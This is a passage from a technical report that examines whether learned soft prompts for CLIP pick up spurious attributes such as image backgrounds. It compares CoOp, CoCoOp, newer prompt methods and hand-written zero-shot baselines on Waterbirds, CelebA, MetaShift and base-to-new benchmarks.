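CoCoOp is not a linear classifier, because its $u$ changes with the image. As an artificial example, suppose the embedding contains the scenery $a$ and a contrast feature $z = ya$, so that waterbirds are brighter than a water background and darker than a land one, and landbirds are the reverse. No linear classifier gets all four groups right. CoCoOp could weight $z$ by $a$, giving a score of $az = y$, which is always correct, but nothing in ordinary training favors that solution.

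### What ordinary training rewards

Sorting the images by group, the average loss that ordinary training minimises is

$$L = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\, L_g,$$

where $L_g$ is the mean loss in group $g$ and $n_g$ is its size. Waterbirds on land have a weight of $56/4{,}795$, or 1.2%. Equal weighting of the four groups would give them 25%, about 21 times as much. For blond men in CelebA the factor is 29, and for outdoor cats in MetaShift it is only 3.

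These weights can give the less robust classifier a lower average loss. Suppose one classifier relies on the background and has a mean loss of 0.05 where bird and background match and 2.0 where they don't. Another relies on the bird and has a mean loss of 0.25 in every group. The average loss on Waterbirds is about 0.15 for the first and 0.25 for the second, so ordinary training favours the first. With equal group weights, the losses are about 1.03 and 0.25, so training favours the second.

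The exceptions have a weight of 1.2%, but their share of the gradient grows as the common images become easy and produce smaller gradients. A flexible model can then memorise the exceptions while still relying on the background. A less flexible model may be unable to fit them, so having few parameters could hurt the worst group instead of protecting it. Sagawa and colleagues saw this when they trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with a strong penalty on large weights, which limits the model's capacity. Under ordinary training, the model classified only 35.7% of the rarest training group correctly, and its worst-group test accuracy was 21.3%, compared with 60.0% under the usual settings. Under GroupDRO, the same penalty improved worst-group test accuracy, to 84.6%. They trained a whole network, so the comparison with a soft prompt is loose, but the result is a good reason not to assume that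 a small parameter count is protective in itself.

The length of training may also affect robustness. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overfitting in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, saved CoOp's vectors after each of 50 passes through the data. The main direction of movement in passes 1–10 was almost at right angles to that in passes 31–50, with inner products between -0.01 and -0.06 on four datasets. That alone is weak evidence, since the inner product of two random directions in 8,192 dimensions has a magnitude of around 0.01. More convincingly, when they repeated the training with movement allowed only along the early directions or only along the late ones, the early directions gave much better test accuracy. They conclude that CoOp learns generalisable features first and spurious ones later.

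Ma and colleagues use "spurious" for whatever lowers test accuracy, and they did not label any particular attribute. The background in Waterbirds may instead be learned first, because it is easy to learn and works for nearly all the training images. The ResNet-50 of Sagawa and colleagues evidently learned it first, since its worst-group accuracy was very low after one pass through the training data and rose later.

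### When the texts for label and background coincide

A prompt may also inherit the problem from CLIP's original training. Setlur and colleagues proved a theorem about this in a small model of contrastive pretraining. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the spurious attribute $a$ equals $y$ with probability $p > 0.5$. An image consists of a robust feature $r$, which is $y$ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, an exact copy of $a$, and some irrelevant noise. There are four equally common captions, one for each value of the label and one for each value of the attribute. Both encoders are linear, the embeddings have two dimensions, and the training data are unlimited. Training minimises

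$$-2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\big[\phi(x)\cdot\omega(t)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[(\phi(x)\cdot\omega(t))^2\big],$$

where $\phi$ and $\omega$ are the image and text encoders. The loss raises the similarity of matching pairs and pushes the similarity of unrelated ones towards zero.

Mostly the same images go with the captions "label $+1$" and "attribute $+1$". At the optimum these captions have identical embeddings, and so do their negative counterparts:

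$$\omega(y{=}{\pm}1) = \omega(a{=}{\pm}1) = (1, \pm 1).$$

The zero-shot classifiers for the label and the attribute are then the same function. On an image where $y$ and $a$ disagree, it is right about exactly one of them, so its label and attribute accuracies in such a group add up to 100%. If it predicts the attribute correctly more than half the time there, its accuracy on the label is below chance.

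The optimal image encoder determines which one it follows. The classifier's output is the sign of

$$\frac{\sin\theta}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\, r + \cos\theta \; a,$$

where the angle $\theta$ gets smaller as $r$ gets noisier. For images with $y = 1$ and $a = -1$, the label is right only when $r$ exceeds $\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}/\tan\theta$. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\theta = 30°$, that threshold is 2.45. Since $r$ averages 1 in this group, the classifier is right about 7% of the time. More data would not help, because the result already assumes an unlimited amount.

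Real CLIP does not behave this badly. If its text embeddings for birds and backgrounds coincided exactly, an accuracy of at least 90.6% on the background would leave at most 9.4% for the bird in the mismatched groups. Setlur and colleagues measured a zero-shot worst-group accuracy of 59.4% on Waterbirds, and naming the background in the prompt hardly changed it, so the two kinds of text embedding must differ in some useful way. The theorem's two-dimensional embedding probably explains much of the discrepancy. One of its text dimensions is constant, which leaves a single number to encode both label and attribute. The paper's appendix gives a solution for larger embeddings, in which further text dimensions distinguish label from attribute. The theorem also assumes that the correlation is as strong in the pretraining data as in the task, and nobody has checked this for CLIP's 400 million pairs.

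The theorem covers the four fixed captions, not soft prompts, but it suggests one way prompts could be worse than probes. The two image dimensions are different mixtures of $r$ and $a$, so a linear probe can recover $r$ from them. The captions provide only one direction, which favours $a$, so the restriction to text outputs causes the failure. A soft prompt would help only if its free vectors could reach directions that no caption reaches.

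### A causal account of overfitting

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Misalignment in Vision-Language Model Adaptation from a Causal Perspective*, describe the problem with a causal graph. Hidden factors $G_r$ (relevant to the task) and $G_i$ (irrelevant to it) together produce the image $X$, while only $G_r$ determines the true label. Prompt learning should keep the relevant factors, but it mistakenly keeps some irrelevant ones, $\hat{G}_i$. These affect both the image and the prediction $\hat{Y}$, which opens a confounding path:

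$$X \leftarrow \hat{G}_i \rightarrow \hat{Y}.$$

The factors are unobserved, so it is impossible to adjust for them directly. Zhang and colleagues instead use the front-door formula, which estimates the effect of $X$ on $\hat{Y}$ through an intermediate variable $S$, the task-relevant content of the image:

$$P(\hat{Y}{=}y \mid do(x)) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid x) \sum_{x'} P(y \mid x', s)\,P(x').$$

The notation $do(x)$ means setting the image to $x$ by intervention rather than observing it. In practice, the method trains several prompts to represent different content and combines their predictions.

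The formula is standard, but the graph is an assumption, and the paper contains no theorems. The graph was also designed for a different problem, in which features that help with the training classes mislead on new ones. It assumes that the irrelevant factors are independent of the true label given the pretraining data. In Waterbirds the two are correlated by construction, so the graph would need another link. More fundamentally, the background is part of the image, so a classifier that uses it has a real causal path from image to prediction. The formula removes the background's influence only if $S$ excludes the background, so the original problem of excluding it remains.

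The experiments don't settle the matter, since Zhang and colleagues did not measure accuracy by group. Their full method raised accuracy on unseen classes from 75.1% to 77.4%, but just averaging the predictions of four prompts gave 76.1%, so some of the gain can be explained without a causal account.

### Predictions that experiments can test

The linear boundary follows from algebra, and the theorem holds under its assumptions. The arguments above give conflicting predictions about how a trained prompt uses the background, so experiments have to settle that question. If fixed class names protect a prompt from spurious attributes as they do from random label errors, a soft prompt should have higher worst-group accuracy than a linear probe under ordinary training. Training the class-name vectors as well should then remove much of that advantage. If limited capacity matters more, the linear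 probe should have higher worst-group accuracy.

Accuracy on the rare group's *training* images would help explain a failure. If a prompt misclassifies the 56 waterbirds on land even in training, it has been fitted to the other groups instead, and giving these images more weight should help. If it classifies them correctly but fails on the group's test images, it has probably memorised them, and extra weight would help less. Based on the group weights, GroupDRO should also help more on Waterbirds and CelebA than on MetaShift.

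Because the form is linear, one can check the mechanism directly by computing the cosine between $u$ and the difference of the embeddings for "Bird in front of water." and "Bird in front of a forest." before and after training. If prompts pick up the background, the cosine should rise during ordinary training while worst-group accuracy falls. Measuring both after every pass would also test the account of Ma and colleagues, which predicts that stopping early helps the worst group. If prompts instead learn the background first, as the ResNet-50 did, stopping early should hurt that group.

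## Tests on unseen classes and shifted images

Prompt learning's reputation for overfitting comes from experiments that test a trained prompt on classes missing from its training set, or on images that differ in style or setting from the training images. CoOp does badly on new classes and fairly well on shifted images. These experiments do not measure accuracy by group, so neither result shows whether a prompt relies on spurious attributes.

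### Training on half the classes

The standard test comes from the paper in which Zhou and colleagues proposed CoCoOp. They took 11 datasets, covering everyday objects, pets, cars, flowers, food, aircraft, scenes, textures, satellite images and human actions, and split the classes of each into two equal halves. The prompt trains on 16 images from each class in one half, the base classes. To test it on the other half, the new classes, the experimenter puts their names after the same trained vectors. The two halves get separate scores, so an image from a new class competes only against other new classes. The summary figure is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies:

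$$H = \frac{2 \cdot \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{base}} \cdot \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{new}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{base}} + \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{new}}}.$$

It penalises imbalance. Accuracies of 90% and 50% have an ordinary mean of 70% but a harmonic mean of 64.3%. These are the averages over the 11 datasets, with a ViT-B/16 image encoder:

| Method | Base classes | New classes | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
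| Zero-shot CLIP | 69.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |
| CoOp | 82.7% | 63.2% | 71.7% |
| CoCoOp | 80.5% | 71.7% | 75.8% |

On average, CoOp scores about 13 points higher than zero-shot CLIP on the base classes and 11 points lower on the new ones. It scores below zero-shot CLIP on the new classes of all 11 datasets, by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by more than 21 on UCF101, a dataset of human actions. CoCoOp, which adjusts the prompt to each image, recovers about three quarters of the average loss on new classes and scores only 2 points below CoOp on the base classes. It still scores below zero-shot CLIP on the new classes of seven datasets.

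The comparison somewhat favours zero-shot CLIP because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, people had intensively tuned its hand-written prompts using all the classes in the test data, including the "new" ones.

Zhou and colleagues' explanation that CoCoOp does better because it uses the image is also doubtful. In *A Closer Look at Conditional Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, a variant that feeds fixed random noise into the Meta-Net beat the original CoCoOp on both base and new classes. A variant that feeds in visual information about the class also beat the original, by a wide margin, and one that uses text about the class did almost as well.

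Training length may be part of the explanation. CoCoOp trained for 10 passes through the data, while Zhou and colleagues' original CoOp paper used up to 200 passes with 16 images per class. If the later passes cause most of the harm, as Ma and colleagues' experiments suggest, CoCoOp may benefit just from stopping sooner. ImageNet, where CoOp lost least, has a shorter schedule of 50 passes, but it also has by far the most classes.

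### Where newer methods stand

Later methods have mostly closed the gap on new classes. Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AmPLe*, compiled results for several of them, and *ProCAP* (2026) adds a more recent one:

| Method | Base classes | New classes | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaPLe | 82.3% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| MMRL | 85.7% | 77.2% | 81.2% |
| ProCAP | 85.4% | 77.6% | 81.3% |
| MMRL with AmPLe | 86.4% | 79.1% | 82.6% |

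MMRL projects one set of trained tokens into both encoders. AmPLe combines predictions from two CLIP models and adds class descriptions written by GPT-4, so its lead does not come purely from better prompts. Small differences between the top methods mean little. For example, ProCAP's harmonic mean is 81.3% when computed from the average accuracies, but 81.1% when computed for each dataset and then averaged.

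All four methods beat zero-shot CLIP's 74.2% on new classes, whereas CoOp fell to 63.2%. The poor score therefore seems specific to CoOp rather than typical of prompt learning.

The encoder matters more than any of these methods. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues, 2026) reports zero-shot accuracy on all classes of the same 11 datasets of 65.3% for CLIP's ViT-B/16 and 83.8% for PE-Core-L, a newer and larger model. When Bensaid and colleagues gave existing methods for frozen encoders the same image features, none materially improved on a simple linear probe that also uses the class names.

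Marouf, Oublal and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Mode Connectivity for Base-to-Novel Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, offer an explanation for the trade-off between base and new classes. Training on labelled images moves the text embeddings away from their zero-shot positions, while a penalty like KgCoOp's pulls them back, and both act on the same few vectors. At the end of training, the two gradients pointed in opposing directions in all eight cases that Marouf and colleagues measured. That alone is weak evidence, because the gradients of two terms must largely cancel wherever training on their sum has converged. Stronger evidence is that none of seven alternative single-prompt designs clearly did better than adjusting the weight of the penalty.

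Their own method trains a separate prompt for each aim and mixes the text embeddings, weighting the specialised prompt at 20% and the general one at 80%. It raised the harmonic mean over the single-prompt method it extends by 0.78 points when training started from CoOp and by 0.33 points when it started from KgCoOp, so separating the aims evidently helps a little.

### Scoring all the classes together

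In *DeCoOp* (2024), Zhou and colleagues at Nanjing University, a different team from the one behind CoOp, objected to scoring base and new classes separately, because a deployed classifier isn't told in advance which group an image belongs to. Separate scores miss cases where a prompt would lead the classifier to give a new-class image a base-class name, because base-class names are not among the options when new classes are tested.

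They illustrated the problem with a dataset of car models. Zero-shot CLIP gave a base-class name to 8% of the new-class cars, and CoOp did so for 13%. They also computed the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen base-class image gets a higher "this is a base class" score than a randomly chosen new-class image. It fell from 86.2% with zero-shot CLIP to 78.3% with CoOp. CoOp was also less accurate among the new cars alone, at 61.5% against 75.0% for CLIP.

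The table gives Zhou and colleagues' averages over the 11 datasets. Their harmonic means differ from the earlier ones because they reran the methods and averaged each dataset's harmonic mean.

| Method | Harmonic mean | Accuracy over all classes | AUROC, base against new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 70.8% | 63.9% | 80.7% |
| CoOp | 72.1% | 65.6% | not listed |
| CoCoOp | 74.7% | 67.7% | 78.7% |
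| DeCoOp | 76.1% | 69.7% | 91.6% |

CoCoOp recovers much of the new-class accuracy, but it is slightly worse than zero-shot CLIP at telling base classes from new ones, which the harmonic mean does not measure.

DeCoOp separates deciding whether an image belongs to a base or a new class from classifying it. In the simplest version, zero-shot CLIP makes the first decision, then CoOp's prompt classifies the images judged to be base and the hand-written prompt classifies the rest. This version reaches 68.0% accuracy over all classes, more than either classifier alone. The full method trains three detectors, each with a different part of the base classes held out as if they were new. Each detector learns to make confident predictions on the remaining base classes and uncertain ones on the held-out classes.

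The objection is sound, but it doesn't change the overall ranking of these four methods. Zhou and colleagues had already included a combined test in the original CoCoOp paper, reporting 65.2% for zero-shot CLIP, 65.6% for CoOp and 69.1% for CoCoOp. The choice of measure matters more in individual cases. On aircraft models, CoOp has a lower harmonic mean than zero-shot CLIP (29.4% against 30.3%) but a higher accuracy over all classes (24.8% against 23.9%).

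### ImageNet in other styles

On shifted images, CoOp compares well with both zero-shot CLIP and a linear probe. Zhou and colleagues trained on 16 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and tested on four other datasets that use the same classes or a subset of them. ImageNetV2 repeats the original collection process with new photographs. ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches, ImageNet-A contains natural photographs selected because they fool existing classifiers, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and sculptures. These are the results with ViT-B/16, including those for CoCoOp from the later paper:

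| Method | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 66.7% | 60.8% | 46.2% | 47.8% | 74.0% |
| Linear probe | 65.9% | 56.3% | 34.8% | 35.7% | 58.4% |
| CoOp, 16 vectors | 71.9% | 64.2% | 46.7% | 48.4% | 74.3% |
| CoOp, 4 vectors | 71.7% | 64.6% | 47.9% | 49.9% | 75.1% |
| CoCoOp, 4 vectors | 71.0% | 64.1% | 48.8% | 50.6% | 76.2% |

The linear probe is less than a point behind zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet, but 11 points behind on average across the four shifted datasets. CoOp with four vectors is 2 points ahead of zero-shot CLIP on that average. This is probably the best evidence outside the noisy-label experiments that keeping the text encoder and the class names protects a classifier. But the models were trained on few images per class, which puts the probe at a disadvantage because it has to learn 1,000 class vectors from scratch.

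CoOp raised CLIP's accuracy by 5 points on ImageNet but by only about 2 on the shifted datasets, so much of what the prompt learned was useful only for images like those in its training set. Zhou and colleagues concluded that CoOp makes CLIP more robust to distribution shift, which is true if robustness means accuracy on the shifted images. But the drop in accuracy from ImageNet to the shifted datasets grew, from 9.6 points for zero-shot CLIP to 12.4 for CoOp with four vectors.

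CoOp's accuracy on shifted images also depends on the number of vectors. Across four image encoders and four shifted datasets, CoOp fell below zero-shot CLIP in 5 of 16 comparisons with 16 vectors and in 1 of 16 with 4 vectors. Fewer vectors presumably leave less room to fit details of the training set.

Learned prompts perform less well when the classes change as well as the images. Zhou and colleagues applied prompts trained on ImageNet to the other ten datasets, where CoOp averaged 63.9% and CoCoOp 65.7%. Zero-shot CLIP averages 65.1%, according to Song and colleagues, so CoOp's prompt transfers less well to new classes than to a new style of image.

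The appendix of the CoCoOp paper includes a test closer to the problem in Waterbirds. It uses DOSCO-2k, a set of seven datasets in which the test images have different contexts from the training images, as measured by a network trained to recognise places. With ViT-B/16, zero-shot CLIP averaged 67.2% accuracy, CoOp 73.3% and CoCoOp 72.7%. Learned prompts can therefore improve accuracy in unfamiliar settings. The published results do not include accuracy in familiar settings, so we can't tell how much of the gain was lost when the setting changed.

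### Attributes that accompany a class

In *Black Sheep in the Herd*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) linked poor results on new classes directly to spurious attributes. They began with methods that add a language model's descriptions to the class names. For a mountain bike, the model lists wheels and a handle, but also trees and a road. Looking at five training images per class, they removed by hand the attributes that were not part of the object.

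Spurious attributes made up less than 7% of the lists. Removing them raised new-class accuracy, averaged over four datasets, from 65.3% to 67.7% for a method called CPL and from 66.1% to 67.7% for another called ArGue. Base-class accuracy also rose slightly. Telling the language model to concentrate on the object itself only reduced the share of spurious attributes from 6.1% to 5.8%.

Their probing method, Spurious Attribute Probing (SAP), automates the search. GPT-4V, a model that accepts images, first lists what is visible in the training images and judges which items are parts of the object. A second step checks whether the other items matter for classification. It uses a concept bottleneck model, which scores an image against the text embedding $e_j$ of every attribute and combines the scores linearly:

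$$s_i(x) = \sum_j W_{ij}\, \big(f(x) \cdot e_j\big).$$

The weights $W_{ij}$ come from training on labelled images. An attribute that is not part of the object counts as spurious for class $i$ if its weight is at least as large as the smallest weight among the object's real parts. Sea and lake had some of the largest weights for "fireboat", as did grass and path for "park bench".

The weights are only indirect evidence about CLIP because training fits them to the labelled images. A large weight on "sea" shows that the image embedding encodes the sea and that the sea predicts fireboats in this dataset, but the zero-shot classifier, or a particular soft prompt, may not use that information.

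Cleaning up the descriptions cannot stop a prompt from learning the same cues from the images, so Tian and colleagues added a remedy called Spurious Attribute Shielding (SAS). For each spurious attribute, an image generator produces 16 pictures, such as streetlights for the class "vehicle". The prompt then has to distinguish real vehicles from streetlights as an additional task:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda L_{\text{pseudo}}.$$

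Here $L$ is the usual loss and $L_{\text{pseudo}}$ is the cross-entropy for distinguishing each class from its spurious attributes. A classifier that recognises vehicles by streetlights has a high $L_{\text{pseudo}}$.

To measure the effect, Tian and colleagues removed all images that closely resembled a class's spurious attributes from the test set. The table shows PromptSRC's accuracy on the full test set and on the remaining images. PromptSRC is one of the methods that stay close to the hand-written prompt.

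| Dataset | PromptSRC, all images | PromptSRC, without the cues | With SAS, all images | With SAS, without the cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 72.5% | 63.1% | 73.8% | 68.6% |
| Pets | 87.5% | 74.1% | 88.3% | 77.2% |
| Aircraft | 39.7% | 21.4% | 39.5% | 26.4% |

Accuracy is 9 to 18 points lower on images without the cues. SAS raises accuracy on those images by 3 to 5 points and changes it much less on the full test set, as one would expect if SAS reduces reliance on the cues.

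The generated pictures also add training data, which could explain part of the improvement. Varying the threshold for calling an attribute spurious partly tests this. Averaged over 11 datasets and 11 methods, new-class accuracy was 77.4% with the threshold described above, 76.2% with a threshold of 0, which admits many harmless attributes, and 74.8% with a threshold of 1, which admits few. So the choice of attributes matters, not just the number of pictures.

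Tian and colleagues did not report zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on the images without cues, so their experiment does not establish whether training *creates* the problem. Zero-shot accuracy might drop just as far, either because CLIP already relied on the cues or because an aircraft without sky behind it is harder to recognise for other reasons.

### Overfitting to classes and overfitting to spurious attributes

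The base-to-new test measures how much a prompt overfits to its classes, meaning that its vectors work well with the class names used in training and badly with others. Worst-group accuracy measures overfitting to a spurious attribute, where the prompt relies on a cue that fails for some images of the classes it trained on. The Waterbirds test involves no new classes, because both class names are present in training.

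A prompt can pass the new-class test by relying on the background. Suppose a prompt is trained on photographs of gulls and woodpeckers and learns to emphasise habitat. It will probably do well on albatrosses and wrens, since most albatross pictures show the sea and most wren pictures show leaves, but it would still fail on a gull in a forest. New classes from the same collection tend to have the same kind of correlation between object and scenery.

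Conversely, a prompt trained on "waterbird" and "landbird" might be useless for distinguishing car models but still classify birds correctly on any background. CoOp's 11-point loss on new classes alone is therefore no reason to expect low worst-group accuracy.

The shifted versions of ImageNet have a similar limitation. ImageNetV2 repeats the original collection process, so it should preserve most of the links between objects and their surroundings. Sketches usually leave out colour and texture as well as scenery, so a drop in accuracy on them has several possible causes. In Song and colleagues' comparison, DiMPLe, a method designed to separate invariant features from spurious ones, does slightly worse than zero-shot CLIP on both new classes and shifted images. This result is hard to interpret because the method may not work, or it may reduce a kind of error that neither test measures.

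Most of these tests also use only 16 images per class, while studies on Waterbirds typically train on all 4,795 images. About 5% of the waterbirds in that training set (56 images) are on land, so a random sample of 16 waterbirds contains none on land about 44% of the time. A prompt trained on such a sample has no waterbird examples that contradict the background cue.

Finally, methods that stay close to zero-shot CLIP score well on new classes, because zero-shot CLIP is a strong baseline there, but they may do poorly in the worst group. On Waterbirds, Setlur and colleagues found zero-shot CLIP far less accurate in the worst group than a linear classifier trained with GroupDRO. A prompt held close to the zero-shot classifier may therefore keep most of that classifier's errors on waterbirds on land.

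## Hand-written prompts and prompts tuned without labelled images

The usual baseline for judging whether training makes a prompt less robust is CLIP with a hand-written prompt. Published worst-group accuracies for this baseline differ by up to 56 points even with the same encoder and dataset, and the wording of the class texts seems to account for much of the difference. Better wording can improve robustness without training. Some methods train a soft prompt without labelled images, using sentences or the test image itself instead.

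### Six baselines for one model

The table below gives zero-shot results for ViT-L/14 from six studies, three of which have not appeared earlier in this report. *SAGE* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses a hand-written template for each image. *Debiasing Vison-Language Models with Text-Only Training* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) trains a soft prompt on sentences. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tunes a prompt on each test image. This is a different team from the one that studied how CoOp overfits.

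| Study | Waterbirds wording | Worst group | CelebA wording | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | "a type of bird, a photo of a {class}." | 26.5% | "a photo of a celebrity with {class}." | 27.0% |
| Ye and colleagues | "a photo of a {class}" | 27.6% | "a photo of a {class}" | 74.0% |
| Ma and colleagues | "a photo of a {class}" | 32.9% | not tested | |
| Jiang and colleagues | "a photo of a {class}" | 43.2% | "a photo of a {class}" | 82.9% |
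| Yang and colleagues | "This is a picture of a {class}" | 45.3% | "A photo of a people with {class}" | 72.8% |
| Setlur and colleagues | "This is the image of a {class}." | 59.4% | different task | |

Some of these wordings are less certain than others. Ye and colleagues give theirs as an example template, and Yang and colleagues give theirs as the starting phrase for all the prompts they compare.

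The results differ most on CelebA, where Zhu and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 27.0% and Jiang and colleagues report 82.9%. Their average accuracies are nearly the same (85.9% and 85.8%). Answering "not blond" for every test image would be right 86.7% of the time, so these averages are not very informative.

The test group sizes show that Zhu and colleagues' classifier did worst on blond women. If either non-blond group had scored 27.0%, the average could not have been above 72.4%, so the worst group must be a blond one. It can't be the 180 blond men, because 48 correct answers would give 26.7% and 49 would give 27.2%. The classifier therefore got about 670 of the 2,480 blond women right. A classifier that relied on gender should do better on blond women than on blond men. This one seems simply to choose "non-blond hair" far too often.

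The class names may explain the disagreement on CelebA. Zhu and colleagues used "blond hair" and "non-blond hair", so only the prefix "non-" distinguishes the two texts for the text encoder. Jiang and colleagues do not state their class names for CelebA, so this explanation cannot be confirmed. The template alone is a less likely explanation, because worst-group accuracy on CelebA stayed between 74.0% and 83.9% when Ye and colleagues tried several ways of choosing among 80 templates. On Waterbirds, accuracy ranged from 27.6% to 47.8% with the same choices, so the template could account for much of the disagreement there.

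### Why a few words matter so much

A small extension of the earlier picture of the embedding shows how wording can have such a large effect. Let $\mu$ be the part that all the images in a dataset have in common, so that a typical embedding is $f(x) = \mu + y\,b + a\,s$, with $b$ for the bird and $s$ for the scenery. The score for "waterbird" over "landbird" is then

$$u \cdot f(x) = u \cdot \mu + y\,(u \cdot b) + a\,(u \cdot s).$$

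The term $u \cdot \mu$ is an offset that pushes every image towards the same class. Suppose $u \cdot b = 0.02$ and $u \cdot s = 0.01$. With no offset, the typical image in every group is classified correctly. With an offset of $-0.02$, the typical waterbird on land scores $-0.01$ and is classified as a landbird, while the typical images in the other three groups are still classified correctly. With an offset of $+0.02$, the typical landbird on water is misclassified instead. The classifier relies on scenery to the same extent in all three cases, but its worst-group accuracy and which group is worst both depend on the offset.

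The published scores appear to include both kinds of failure. Jiang and colleagues' 43.2% matches 974 correct answers out of 2,255 landbirds, and no number out of 642 waterbirds rounds to it. Ma and colleagues' 32.87% matches 211 out of 642 waterbirds and no number of landbirds. Both papers give "a photo of a" as the template, so the stated wording can't fully explain the difference. A final full stop, the way of cropping images or some other detail may have been enough to change which failure occurred.

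The offset also makes it risky to compare encoders. Zhu and colleagues' zero-shot scores on Waterbirds range from 26.5% to 54.2% across five versions of CLIP, with ViT-L/14 the worst and ResNet-50 the best. Jiang and colleagues' scores for four versions range from 40.0% to 45.9%, with ResNet-50 the worst. Whether the larger model looks less robust therefore depends on whose baseline one uses.

Wording matters less on MetaShift, probably because "cat" and "dog" are common words with clear meanings, whereas "landbird" is rare and "non-blond" is a negation. Both teams report an average accuracy of 96.2% for ViT-L/14. Their worst-group accuracies are 93.2% and 90.8%, a difference that could come from two images of outdoor cats.

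The apparent effect of training a prompt therefore depends on which published baseline it is compared with. A soft prompt with a worst-group accuracy of 25% on CelebA would seem harmless compared with one baseline but very harmful compared with another.

### Naming the spurious attribute

If CLIP confuses birds with backgrounds, an obvious remedy is to mention both. Zhu and colleagues tested "a type of bird, a photo of a {class} on {group}.", where the group is land or water, and "a photo of a celebrity, a {group} with {class}.", where it is man or woman. Such a classifier compares the image with one text per group, finds the best match and keeps only the class. These are its worst-group accuracies:

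| Encoder | Prompt | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Class only | 54.2% | 55.0% | 86.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Class and attribute | 46.4% | 53.4% | 84.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | Class only | 26.5% | 27.0% | 93.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | Class and attribute | 25.4% | 66.9% | 93.9% |

The 40-point gain on CelebA most likely arose because the longer prompt happened to correct a bad offset, so it is weak evidence that naming gender removes gender bias. The worst group before the change was probably blond women, and the worst group afterwards can't be blond men either, because no whole number of correct answers out of 180 gives the reported accuracy (120 give 66.7% and 121 give 67.2%). The average also fell, from 85.9% to 83.1%, which would be expected if the new wording made "blond" a more frequent answer and moved errors to non-blond people. With ResNet-50, naming gender slightly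 lowered the score.

There is a general reason not to expect much from this remedy. Suppose the text encoder represents class and attribute by adding a vector for each, so that the text for class $y$ and attribute $a$ has the embedding $c + y\,t + a\,q$. Its similarity to an image is

$$f(x)\cdot c + y\,\big(f(x)\cdot t\big) + a\,\big(f(x)\cdot q\big).$$

The best-matching attribute adds the same amount, $|f(x)\cdot q|$, to both classes' scores, so it cancels and the decision depends only on $f(x)\cdot t$, exactly as it would without the attribute. If the word "waterbird" itself evokes water, that association is part of $t$ and still affects the decision. Real text embeddings are not exact sums of class and attribute vectors, and normalisation changes their lengths, so the longer prompt does have some effect, though not necessarily a good one.

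Two other studies found smaller changes. Yang and colleagues, using the same kind of combined prompt without training, raised ViT-L/14 from 45.3% to 47.2% on Waterbirds and from 72.8% to 78.4% on CelebA. Setlur and colleagues compared it with a prompt that tells the model to ignore the attribute:

| Content of the prompt | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA (gender), worst group | CelebA (gender), average |
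|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 59.4% | 92.0% | 77.7% | 81.1% |
| Class, with an instruction to ignore the attribute | 61.4% | 92.6% | 86.7% | 90.3% |
| Class and attribute | 57.4% | 88.2% | 78.5% | 83.1% |

Their CelebA task reverses the usual one. The classifier predicts gender, with hair colour as the spurious attribute, so these figures are not comparable with the other CelebA results.

Setlur and colleagues conclude that telling the model to ignore the attribute made no substantial difference. That is true of Waterbirds, but on their CelebA task worst-group accuracy rose by 9 points. Average accuracy rose by as much, so the gap between the two stayed at about 3.5 points. The new wording evidently made the classifier better at recognising gender in general, but no less dependent on hair colour.

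CLIP learned from captions, not instructions, so "ignore the background" only adds words to the prompt, including "background". The same experiment with Llama-2, a language model, also gave mixed results. Worst-group accuracy fell from 59.3% to 52.8% on a task about toxic comments, and rose from 76.5% to 78.0% on a task about whether one sentence contradicts another.

The name of a spurious attribute seems more useful for subtracting that attribute from the text embeddings. Orth-Cali, which needs no images, uses prompts about the attribute to find its direction in the embeddings and then projects that direction out. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues using ViT-L/14, it reaches 68.8% on Waterbirds and 76.1% on CelebA, against zero-shot scores of 45.3% and 72.8%.

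### SAGE: a different template for each image

SAGE (Spuriousness-Aware Guided Exploration) needs neither training nor the name of the attribute. Ye and colleagues start with 80 general-purpose templates and fill each one with all the class names. For an image $x$ and template $j$, with $w_k^j$ the embedding of the text for class $k$, they compute a separation score:

$$\sigma_j(x) = \max_k \cos\big(f(x), w_k^j\big) - \min_k \cos\big(f(x), w_k^j\big).$$

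SAGE then classifies the image with the highest-scoring template. With two classes, a template's score is the size of the difference between the two similarities. Suppose the similarity to "waterbird" is higher by 0.01 under each of two templates, and the similarity to "landbird" is higher by 0.03 under a third. SAGE predicts "landbird", whereas a majority vote would give "waterbird".

The table gives worst-group accuracies for this rule and for simpler ways of using templates. The means are over three versions of CLIP (ResNet-50, ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14) and two similar models, ALIGN and AltCLIP.

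| Choice of template | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds, mean of five | CelebA, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard template | 27.6% | 36.7% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| All 80 together | 33.3% | 36.2% | 75.5% | 73.2% |
| One at random | 39.6% | 40.1% | 80.4% | 74.9% |
| SAGE | 47.8% | 44.9% | 83.9% | 80.6% |

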